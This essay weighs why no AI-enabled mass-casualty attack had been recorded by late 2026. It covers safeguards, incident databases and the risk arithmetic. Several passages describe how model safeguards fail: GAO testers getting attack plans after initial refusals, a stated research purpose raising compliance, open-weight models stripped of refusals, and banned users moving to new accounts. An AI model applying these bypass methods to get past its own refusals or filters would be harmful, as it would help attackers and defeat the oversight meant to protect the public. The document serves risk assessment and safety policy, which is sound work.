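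Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes worst-case attacks more severe but only moderately increases the severity of more likely uses, such as propaganda and planning. They call an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack with chemical or biological weapons a "Gray Swan", an unlikely but foreseeable event. Their evidence on planning comes largely from the open channels of one Islamic State chat server, where supporters discussed explosives and drones. They could not see private chats, where serious plotters would presumably talk.

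The same research gives a reason not to be too confident. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who wrote one of the first articles on AI and terrorism, admits that he and many other analysts once dismissed warnings about drones. They imagined terrorists copying large US military drones, and assumed that American air power would shoot them down. Islamic State adapted small commercial drones instead. Analysts who picture a biological attack coming from a well-equipped secret laboratory could make the same mistake if a cruder method turns out to be good enough for the attacker.

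### Would attackers change their minds?

The explanation fits lone attackers and insurgents well. Most of the attackers in the bombings and shootings described earlier already had a weapon or years of practice with one. Boko Haram wants to capture bases and hold territory, and ASIS International reports that the group used AI partly to build bombs that would kill fewer of its own fighters. A contagious disease would kill more of them, because it would spread through the group's own camps.

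What people want depends partly on what they think they can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker wants only to kill as many people as possible. He thinks a bomb has a 50% chance of working and would kill 10 people, so he expects it to kill 5. He thinks a biological weapon would kill 1,000 but has only a 0.1% chance of working, so he expects it to kill 1 and chooses the bomb.

| His estimate of the biological weapon's chance of working | Deaths he expects from it | Deaths he expects from the bomb | His choice |
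|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | Bomb |
| 0.4% | 4 | 5 | Bomb |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | Biological weapon |

If AI quadrupled the biological weapon's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.4%, the attacker would still build the bomb, and nobody studying his behaviour would notice a change. A further improvement to 1% would make him choose the biological weapon instead. A long record of conventional attacks is therefore weak evidence about what attackers would do with much better models.

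Real attackers don't do calculations like this, and many care more about speed, publicity or a particular victim than about the number of deaths. But the abandoned plots suggest that some do consider what is feasible. These attackers prefer bombs because the alternatives require difficult laboratory work, so their preference isn't really a separate explanation from that difficulty, and it could disappear if the work became easier.

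The table relies on the attacker's own estimate, which a chatbot's encouragement could inflate. If that encouragement led an attacker to give up a workable bomb for a hopeless biological project, it would save lives, at least until better models improved the project's chances.

Even if nearly all attackers kept to conventional weapons, the few exceptions could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups set out to commit mass murder each year, and 995 of them would never consider anything but guns and bombs. If each of the other five has a 0.1% chance of success with a biological weapon, there would be one successful biological attack every 200 years on average. If AI raises that chance to 5%, there would be one every four years, even though the 995 behave as before.

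Skilled people do occasionally want to use biological weapons. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist in the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Binder found that the few sophisticated biological cases on record were crimes involving insiders like this, who already had training and access and so didn't need a chatbot.

Nobody knows how many others would want to use unconventional weapons if it became easier, and the doubling that Righetti assumes is a guess. Binder recommends more research into why attackers choose them over conventional ones, for example by interviewing convicted attackers. His team has not done such interviews, partly because of the cost and the ethical problems.

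## Have safeguards and account bans prevented attacks?

AI developers say they stop people from getting help with biological weapons, which matters if even a few people a year would use one once it became easier. Another explanation for the lack of catastrophes, then, is that companies switched on stronger protections when models crossed the thresholds, and that the protections worked. This explanation would fit the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, in which experts expected well-protected models and DNA screening together to bring the risk most of the way back to its original level.

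Safeguards probably help explain why attackers seem to have done so little with the strongest models. They explain much less of the general lack of catastrophic misuse, because almost anybody can get help from many weaker but still capable models, and those have not led to any known catastrophe either.

### How does each safeguard work?

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application". This safeguard is weaker when a request is not clearly malicious, since a model usually has only the information the user provides.

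A filter is a separate program that checks conversations for dangerous topics, so it can catch a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic put filters for hacking, biology and chemistry on Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. These filters can pass a flagged request to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

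Anthropic's own tests suggest that these filters make a real difference. In the safety document for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the filter kept passing the tasks to Opus 4.8. But a hacker who triggers the filter can still use Opus 4.8, and other hackers had already done a lot of damage with Opus models.

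Account monitoring tracks what a user does over time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators find suspicious activity through automated tools, outside partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. Then they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the filters. For its two newest models, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even from customers whose traffic it had previously promised not to keep. This should help investigators spot a plan spread over many harmless-looking conversations.

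Restricted access keeps most people from using a model at all. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. It had a strong reason to limit access, since it judged that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The last safeguard is a report to the police, which can reduce the number of people who are free to attack, even after a chatbot has answered their questions. The other safeguards reduce a different term in the formula from the first section, the share of would-be attackers who get useful help.

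Developers use several safeguards at once because they expect each to fail sometimes. If three safeguards each miss 20% of malicious requests and fail independently, only 0.8% of those requests get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the failures are probably related. A cover story that gets past the model may also get past the filter and the investigator, and if the same stories work on all three, 20% of malicious requests get through. Each company's safeguards presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and outsiders can't tell where.

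### What do disrupted operations prove?

Developers often cite operations they have disrupted. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine months of them. OpenAI's October 2025 report, which IT Brew summarises, describes banned accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government and to Russian-speaking criminal groups.

Banning an account does not always prevent an attack. Many of Anthropic's cases ended after the damage was done, such as the 2025 extortion campaign that may have affected 17 organisations. Other users had barely begun when they were banned. OpenAI banned one who wanted help designing a tool for monitoring social media, and it reported that such users had not used its models to carry out any monitoring. They might have gone ahead with another company's model or with ordinary programmers, or lost interest.

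OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities. This is reassuring about the models of 2025, but if attackers were getting little that they could not have got elsewhere, banning their accounts would not have held them back for long.

Some banned users return. The platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude, described in an earlier section, was back within days. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind the platform. The ban inconvenienced the operator, and Anthropic learned something about him from the investigation, but he kept going.

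The better evidence for safeguards concerns the strongest models. Anthropic says that none of the misuse cases in its September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model to copy the original's capabilities. This statement is more convincing because the report covers only the most notable cases. Serious misuse of Anthropic's best models would have been very notable, so the company is unlikely to have found any and left it out.

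Attackers wanted those models. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days tried to get an unreleased Claude model and failed. Intruders who had only Opus models still broke into dozens of organisations, so they would probably have used stronger ones if they could.

Still, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three months when the report's coverage ended in August. The statement also leaves out any misuse that Anthropic didn't notice. The exception is hard to dismiss, because WDBO quotes Anthropic describing it as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign". A successful copy of a model would not have Anthropic's filters or be monitored by its investigators.

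### Two decisions about calling the police

On October 18, 2026, police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. The Straits Times' *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* reports that Interpol had flagged the conversations. Prosecutors told the court that he intended to "start murdering people in Sydney", and that the outcome could be "catastrophic" if he was released and broke his bail conditions.

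The safeguards may have saved lives in this case, but nobody can say so yet. The man was charged with using a phone or internet service to menace, harass or offend, which concerns what he wrote rather than any preparation for an attack. The newspaper didn't mention a weapon. His lawyer said there was "no weight behind" the words, written in a stressed tirade after his client had tried to get Claude's help with an ear infection. The court kept the man in custody for a mental health assessment.

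In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account that Jesse Van Rootselaar had used to discuss scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it chose not to. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and 11 days after that, The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's decision not to report her. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported in July that British Columbia would sue OpenAI over that failure.

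OpenAI's monitoring correctly identified someone dangerous, but banning her achieved almost nothing. Mother Jones found that she quickly switched to her second account, which OpenAI didn't discover until after the attack.

A call to the police might have prevented the shooting, since Van Rootselaar had a history of psychiatric hospitalisation and officers would have had eight months to act. But the clearest signs of preparation in the published messages, such as the photo of her homemade magazine, date from September onwards, after the ban. In June the police would have had only the earlier conversations to go on. Linking the second account to the first could have mattered at least as much as calling the police, because it would have given OpenAI a second and much stronger reason to report her.

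The two cases show the risks of reporting too readily and of waiting too long. A company that reports every alarming conversation will mostly report people who were venting, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, as the earlier example of a million questions about toxins suggests. If it waits until a threat is clearly imminent, it will miss people who take months to prepare. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's investigation, wants AI companies to report illegal activity to the police. Such a rule might not have covered Van Rootselaar's first account, since it is not clear that anything she wrote there was a crime.

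### What got past the safeguards?

The GAO published its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on November 18, 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, the investigators chose the four most-used chatbots and randomly assigned two to plan a bombing meant to kill many people and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. They used the consumer versions available that spring: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The report doesn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

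FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that every chatbot refused at first but eventually supplied information that could help an attacker. The safeguards did stop some prompts. According to one company, of more than 300 prompts from the investigators, a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and another share were redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of the GAO said that investigators nonetheless "got the nefarious information that we were after".

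OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three of them, about 1%, fell short of its policies. Either those three provided most of the help that mattered, or ChatGPT helped largely through answers that OpenAI considers acceptable individually. The second possibility is harder to fix. People have innocent reasons to ask when a public event takes place, for example, and a model that refused such questions would be much less useful to them. OpenAI says that its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that led to the three bad answers. This is encouraging, but replaying old prompts doesn't test how the model would respond to a real attacker, who would try something else after a refusal.

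Monitoring did worse than the refusals. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Late detection could still help stop a real attack, because an attacker needs time to carry out a plan. But it would help only if the company told someone who could find the attacker.

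SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said in its defence that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that it considered the GAO's accounts less risky than free or foreign ones because they were paid and based in the United States. Such accounts are probably less risky on average, but most of the people in the attacks described earlier lived in the United States or Canada, where anybody with a bank card can open a paid one.

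Anthropic said the GAO had run too few trials for statistical conclusions and had tested the products at only one point in time, and the GAO agreed. A more important limit here is that the GAO asked about conventional explosives, drones and firearms, while developers built their strongest protections for biological and chemical weapons, as their thresholds require. The test is good evidence that ordinary refusals don't stop a determined person, but only indirect evidence about the filters meant to prevent a catastrophe.

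Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) covers more models and more kinds of attack. The models refused 57% of its prompts outright. In another 15% of responses, the model began with a refusal but then supplied the content. DW reports that 32% of the answers were usable.

That figure doesn't describe what a typical user would get. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about the benchmark from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says that 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and that somebody had deliberately removed the safety training from two of those. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model received the same number of prompts, and every one of those compliant answers was usable, the other 25 models would still average about 27% ((27 × 32 − 189) ÷ 25), so the stripped models didn't raise the overall average by much.

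Refusals also varied by topic. Models turned down about 80% of the requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, buying firearms or improvised chemical weapons. *Guardrails Under Test* suggests that developers prepared for the questions they expected. The low refusal rate for chemical weapons is the most worrying, because capability thresholds were meant to cover such weapons. When asked about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the testers could find online.

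Models complied with 17% of the requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the stated purpose was research. (Press reports of a rise from 32% to 42% mix two measures, since the 32% is the share of usable answers to all the prompts.) Refusals therefore work best against people who say what they are planning. Some attackers do, as Van Rootselaar's early conversations show, so refusals provide some protection, but not much against careful attackers.

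Results also vary widely between companies. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests from late 2025 in which simulated users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings talked to chatbots. On average, the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases, whereas Meta AI assisted in 97% of its responses and Perplexity in 100%.

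An attacker refused by one chatbot could therefore have got what he wanted from another within minutes. But plotters don't seem to try many chatbots. ChatGPT appears in eight of the 12 plots that ICCT counted, most likely because it is the chatbot people already have. A refusal might be enough to end such a plotter's attempt, although he could just as easily use a search engine.

### Successful prevention looks like a lack of attackers

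The public record since 2023 would contain no catastrophes whether safeguards had stopped every would-be mass killer or nobody had ever tried. The table shows two hypothetical worlds with the same expected number of attacks.

| | Many plotters, strong safeguards | Few plotters, useless safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People a year who seek AI help with a mass-casualty weapon | 200 | 10 |
| Share whom safeguards stop | 95% | 0% |
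| People who get help | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success with help | 1% | 1% |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected attacks a year if companies dropped the safeguards | 2 | 0.1 |

For simplicity, the table assumes that people who don't get help never succeed. Both worlds would have roughly one attack a decade, but dropping the safeguards would be a disaster in the first and make no difference in the second.

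In practice, we can't reliably tell from the companies' own records whether they are blocking 190 plotters a year, as in the first scenario, or none, as in the second. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, which seems to fit the first scenario, but nobody has publicly established how many of them were plotters.

A controlled experiment would settle the question, but no company can turn off its safeguards for half its users to see whether more attacks follow. The remaining option is to look for places where capable models are already available without working safeguards.

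### What can open-weight models tell us?

Open-weight models come closest to that experiment, because people who run one privately have no account to ban and nobody watching for suspicious questions. The models' built-in refusals are also weak. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of every one. Versions with the safeguards removed circulate on the same public sites as the originals, and developers can't recall them.

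If safeguards on closed models were the only thing preventing a catastrophe, attackers could get around them by using an open-weight model of similar ability. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four months, though the gap varies by task. Developers made their first precautionary declarations about biological weapons between May and August 2025. With a four-month lag, comparable open-weight models would have arrived between September and December 2025, and anyone with suitable hardware could have been using them for about a year by December 2026.

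No known catastrophe has come from them. So for models at about the mid-2025 level, something other than company safeguards must explain much of the absence of catastrophic misuse. The obvious candidates are the difficulty of the laboratory work and the shortage of people who want to attempt it. Screening by DNA suppliers may also contribute, since it applies whichever model the customer used.

This argument is useful, but it depends on attackers switching to open-weight models, and there is little sign that they have. Even Boko Haram's AI units, which were better organised than most plotters, paid for subscriptions to commercial chatbots. If attackers stick with the products they know, safeguards on those products could be preventing attacks even though models without safeguards are available.

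*Guardrails Under Test* argues that this won't last. The article says an open-weight model stripped of its refusals and run on private hardware is close to ideal for terrorists, by the same standards that favoured chatbots and small drones. This seems right for small models but not yet for the best ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download on July 27, 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable. The article replies that somebody could host a stripped version abroad and offer it to anyone with an account, so users wouldn't need their own hardware.

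The lag may also be longer in the skills an attacker needs. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Experience with a model that stops about halfway through an intrusion is little evidence of what would happen if everyone had one that nearly finished.

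Private use also hides evidence of smaller harms. A mass-casualty attack would be impossible to miss, but investigators might never learn that the attackers had used an open-weight model. Failed attempts would usually go unnoticed.

Finally, the comparison with open-weight models is always a few months out of date. It gives some evidence about the biological thresholds of 2025 but almost none about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found to be past its Critical threshold for hacking in September 2026. If open-weight models trail by four months, one that strong would not appear until about January 2027. Until one does, restricted access and monitoring could be preventing serious attacks with the strongest models, but there is no equally strong model without those protections to use for comparison.

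## How much does the absence of a recorded catastrophe tell us?

A year and a half without an AI-enabled catastrophe hardly needs explaining if such events were always going to be rare, although difficult laboratory work, attackers' preference for bombs and company safeguards may all have contributed. That period is fairly good evidence against predictions of a catastrophe every year, but almost no evidence against predictions of one or two a century.

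The absence of a recorded catastrophe also reflects only what is publicly known. The public record comes from journalists, database editors and AI companies, none of whom set out to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

### How do cases get into the record?

Most statistics on AI incidents come from two public collections. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and the organisers ask for submissions even when it's doubtful that an event qualifies. Editors then decide what to include, based on press articles and other published reports. They had catalogued more than 750 incidents by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that the editors record public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on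 whether each claim is true.

The other collection, the OECD's monitor, is mostly automatic. It scans 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day, and AI software picks out and sorts the incidents. The OECD also plans to add court rulings, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. That would help it capture foiled plots, since the details often come out only at trial.

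Both collections miss an attack unless somebody publishes an account of it that mentions AI. A developer writing a threat-intelligence report can read what its users typed, but it often can't see what they did next, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic picks notable ones, so its reports are a good guide to the worst misuse it has found but not to how common misuse is.

### What does the record miss?

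An attack counts as AI-assisted only after someone finds evidence that the attacker used AI. Nearly a week after the Cybertruck explosion, Las Vegas police announced that Matthew Livelsberger had consulted ChatGPT, while they were still reviewing his laptop, phone and watch (Fortune, 2025). Police had good reason to search thoroughly because the case was national news, but less prominent cases may not get such a search.

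Hackers can also use open-weight models to move all their AI use offline, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Companies and governments also keep cases to themselves. The public learned from a newspaper, up to a year after the conversations, that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that data on AI and such weapons is often classified, particularly when it concerns states. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

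People would notice thousands of deaths, but they might not learn that AI had played a part. For a while, they might not even know there had been an attack. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and it took about a year to establish that the poisoning was deliberate. Failed attempts are far easier to miss, because they may leave no victims.

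### What does the record exaggerate?

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. These figures are very weak evidence about catastrophic risk, though people often cite them to argue that AI is becoming more dangerous. The report's examples of incidents show why. They include the chatbot Grok praising Hitler, scammers using fake videos of a Chinese actor to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him, and websites imitating a bankrupt fabric retailer.

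These incidents hurt people, but they don't make an epidemic more likely. Each incident also counts once, so a fake fabric shop adds as much to the total as a nerve gas attack would. Many incidents are malfunctions rather than misuse.

Counting press reports instead would be no better. The AI Incident Database lists three reports for the Palm Springs bombing (*Incident 1104*), 13 for the Pirkkala school stabbing, and 17 for a 2018 accident in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray.

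A severity score is more useful because it lets readers set aside minor incidents like the fake shops. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the harm in each of the database's incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). But a language model assigns the scores from the same reports, so it can't correct for what the reporters got wrong or never heard about.

Some of the growth in incidents follows the growth of AI. The OECD's monitor found a record 435 incidents in January 2026, but *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor's data, reports that incidents have stayed a stable share of all the AI-related events it detects. More incidents could still mean more victims, but the stable share gives no sign that the typical use of AI is becoming more harmful. In a business survey reported by Stanford HAI, the share of organisations with any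 AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the affected organisations tended to have more of them.

Both collections can also overstate AI's role in an attack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 886*, on the Las Vegas explosion, notes that the case might not meet the database's own "but-for" standard, under which the harm would not have happened without the AI system. The editors included it because it was one of the first prominent cases of its kind. Including such cases is sensible for a library of cases, but it makes the total a bad measure of the harm AI caused.

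The automatic labels are less reliable. Classification software lists AI as the main cause of both the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings and describes the intent as "unintentional", so a researcher who filtered the database for deliberate harm would miss both. The OECD's monitor has an entry titled *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons*, where an AI-generated note based on a news article calls AI's role in such attacks "pivotal". The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

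*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls the AI Index counts "severe underestimates", because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law only requires them to report serious cases. This is probably true of everyday harm, since fraud victims, for example, are often too embarrassed to come forward. But we can't learn anything about biological weapons from a large number of unreported scams.

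Even where attacks are common, it is hard to tell what AI added. Bengio and colleagues write that incident reports and threat intelligence on hacking "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a rise in recorded attacks may have other causes, including better detection. They used evidence published before December 2025. Investigators have since documented AI's role in individual break-ins much more clearly, but nobody can yet say how much of the overall rise in hacking is due to AI.

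### What do 18 quiet months do to the odds?

Suppose the record is good enough to rule out a known catastrophe in the about 18 months between May 2025, when Anthropic made the first precautionary declaration, and December 2026. How much should the absence of one change anyone's mind?

Take someone who cannot decide between two views. On one, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3% a year, which was the experts' overall median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study. On the other, it is 1.5%, their median if a model matched expert virologists on a written test. The chance of getting through 18 months without a catastrophe is:

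**At 0.3% a year: 0.997^1.5 = 99.6%**

**At 1.5% a year: 0.985^1.5 = 97.8%**

The absence of a recorded catastrophe was almost equally likely under both views. Its probability under the higher-risk view divided by its probability under the lower-risk view is 0.982, and multiplying the original odds of the higher risk by that number gives the updated odds. If the original odds were even, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 49.5%.

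Each further year without a catastrophe would multiply the odds that the higher risk estimate is correct by 0.985 ÷ 0.997, or about 0.988. Halving those odds would take about 57 such years and would lower the estimate's probability from 50% to 33%. By then, AI will have changed so much that it will no longer matter which estimate was right for the models of 2025.

If anything, these calculations overstate how much the absence of a recorded catastrophe tells us. The forecasters gave their figures for 2028, and if the risk was lower in 2025 and 2026, not seeing one in those years tells us even less about their forecasts. Most of the 0.3% risk may also have nothing to do with AI.

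The absence of a recorded catastrophe does count against forecasts of more frequent catastrophes. If catastrophes happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is *e* (about 2.718) raised to minus the expected number. Under a forecast of one a year, the expected number in this period was 1.5, so the chance of seeing none was e^−1.5, or about 22%.

| Forecast | Chance of 18 quiet months | Probability of this forecast afterwards, if it started level with 0.3% a year |
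|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 97.8% | 49.5% |
| 10% a year | 85.4% | 46% |
| 50% a year | 35.4% | 26% |
| One a year on average | 22.3% | 18% |
| Three a year on average | 1.1% | 1% |

Eighteen months without an event is strong evidence against the forecast of three a year, but weaker evidence against the forecast of one a year, which could still be right. By the usual 95% standard, it rules out only average rates above two a year. At that rate we would expect three events in 18 months, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−3, or about 5%. So when somebody argues that the warnings must have been wrong because nothing has happened, the first thing to ask is what rate they think was forecast.

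The absence of a catastrophe is more informative if it covers several kinds of disaster. Suppose someone gave each of five kinds, such as an epidemic or a nationwide power cut, a 10% chance every year. If the five are independent, the chance that none would happen in 18 months is 0.9^7.5, or about 45%. Counting smaller attacks has a similar effect, because attacks that kill 50 people should be more common than attacks that kill 100,000. But hardly anyone published odds for the smaller attacks, so there are few forecasts to test.

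### How long could the harm take to arrive?

The calculation assumes that a model is dangerous from the day of its release, but somebody first has to start using it, plan an attack, get what they need and carry it out. Investigators then have to discover AI's role and tell the public. The cases so far give some idea of how long these steps take.

| Case | First known use of AI to attack | Attack or detection to public disclosure |
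|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 5 days | 6 days |
| Palm Springs | Almost 4 months | Under 3 weeks |
| Tumbler Ridge | About 8 months | 11 days |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Not public | About 2 months |
| Boko Haram | Unclear, with training from 2023 and most reported use in 2024 | About 2 years |

Conventional attackers in North America needed months at most to prepare, and the public learned of their AI use within weeks. Wars in remote areas take much longer to document. Attackers also take time to adopt a new tool. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but 11 of the 12 plots that ICCT counted date from 2025 or later.

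A biological weapon would take longer than a bomb. Even Aum Shinrikyo needed several years before its first deadly nerve gas attack. As a rough guess, a would-be attacker would take 3 to 12 months to start using a new model and 6 to 24 months to get materials and do the work, and the AI's role would take up to another 6 months to become public. The total is 9 to 42 months, so the first attack using the models of mid-2025 would come to light between about March 2026 and the end of 2028.

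December 2026 is in the first half of that range, so the delay argument is reasonable for now. It also weakens the one conclusion that the absence of a catastrophe could support. If no attack was possible for the first 12 months, only the last six of the 18 months tested the forecasts. At a forecast rate of one catastrophe a year, the chance of seeing none in those six months was 61% (e^−0.5), compared with 22% over all 18 months.

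The argument is much weaker for hacking. Attackers adopted AI agents within months, and misuse had visibly risen by late 2026. Misuse of the strongest systems could still be delayed. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra around January 2027 and hackers adopt them as quickly as they adopted agents, a jump in damage should be visible by the end of 2027. If there is no jump, people who expected open access to such models to cause a disaster should conclude that they overestimated either the models or the attackers.

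The delay argument becomes an excuse when no date would count against it. Someone who says that attacks are coming, but never says by when, has not made a forecast. Postponing the date each time it passes also makes the prediction untestable, as does setting a new date with every new model, since developers release one every few months. A better model may create a new danger, but the prediction about the old one should still be judged by its original date.

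A lack of evidence of preparations should also count against the claim that many people are working toward a biological attack. If the claim were true, some of these people should be ordering materials, ruining experiments, injuring themselves or getting arrested. Anyone who defends the claim by treating the lack of arrests as further proof of secrecy has made it impossible to test.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. This is a good reason to prepare before a disaster, but it isn't evidence that one is more likely.

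### Exaggerated, delayed, prevented or just rare?

People disagree about what the quiet period means. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to saying that the danger was exaggerated, because they think high test scores are a poor guide to what AI does in the world. Jonathan Hall, the UK's reviewer of terrorism laws, raised the possibility more directly in July 2025, when he knew of only one chatbot-assisted plot. The laboratory trial with beginners supports this view for the models of 2025. The absence of a catastrophe adds almost no support, because there would probably have been none so far even if the risk had risen fivefold from 0.3%.

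Stephen Casper and his co-authors at the Belfer Center expect the harm to come later, and *Guardrails Under Test* takes a similar position. Newer models give better laboratory advice, which lends this view some support. But these arguments are about the future, so they are compatible with any number of months so far without a recorded catastrophe.

AI developers such as Anthropic naturally stress prevention, but a quiet record can't distinguish effective safeguards from a shortage of attackers.

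Luca Righetti's model implies that such catastrophes are rare enough that one would be unlikely in so short a period, even if AI helps many more people to engineer a virus. This explanation has an advantage over the others because Righetti and most of the forecasters gave low odds in advance, so they didn't have to adjust them after no catastrophe occurred.

The four explanations can also be true together. Righetti thinks the danger is real and that AI could raise the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. For biological weapons, rarity is the simplest explanation of why no catastrophe has been recorded so far, since it would be enough even if the other three were false. But knowing that such catastrophes are rare doesn't tell us whether the annual risk is 0.15% or 1.0%, which is an important difference.

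### What evidence would separate them?

We would learn much more from counting failed attempts than from waiting through more years without a catastrophe, because there should be many more failures than successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one serious attempt in a hundred succeeds. A 1.5% yearly risk of catastrophe then means an average of 1.5 attempts a year, or 2.25 in 18 months, while a 0.3% risk means 0.45 in 18 months. The chance of no attempts in those 18 months is 11% in the first case and 64% in the second.

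Someone who gave the higher risk a 50% probability would lower it to 14% after learning that there had been no attempts, but only to 49.5% after learning that there had been no catastrophe.

That works only if every attempt becomes public. If people hear about one attempt in five, hearing of none would lower the probability only to 41%. This is why gaps in the record matter so much. Although a catastrophe couldn't stay hidden for long, the record leaves out the smaller events that would show how close one is.

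*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic version of this reasoning for hacking. Jackson and colleagues argue that many capability thresholds have little connection to empirical evidence, and they suggest using a Bayesian network. This is a model that links the factors behind a risk, such as how skilled attackers are and how well defences work, so that new evidence about one factor changes the estimates of the others. Their worked example is phishing, where there are plenty of data. For biological attacks, researchers would have to guess most of the numbers, but even a rough network would force them to write down in advance what they expect to see.

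| If investigators found | It would mainly support |
|---|---|
| More failed attempts each year, with attackers getting further before they fail | Delay |
| Many people with AI-written plans whom suppliers or police stopped while they were buying materials | Prevention |
| Almost no serious attempts, years after strong open-weight models became available | Exaggeration, or a lack of people who want to try |
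| A few serious attempts by skilled groups, and no rise among beginners | Rarity |

The evidence for each row is thin. The one alleged attempt to make a toxin for an attack, in Gujarat, involved a trained doctor and a handler, and AI's role is doubtful. The case would fit the last row, but a single case can't establish a pattern. Anthropic's five research projects also involved skilled people, but nobody has established that any of them sought a weapon.

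The hundreds of ChatGPT users are the biggest missed opportunity to learn about intent, because nobody may have checked what they did next. If all of them were curious or testing the chatbot, that would be some evidence that few people want to attempt catastrophic misuse. It would be much more alarming than anything in the public record if even three or four had started buying equipment.
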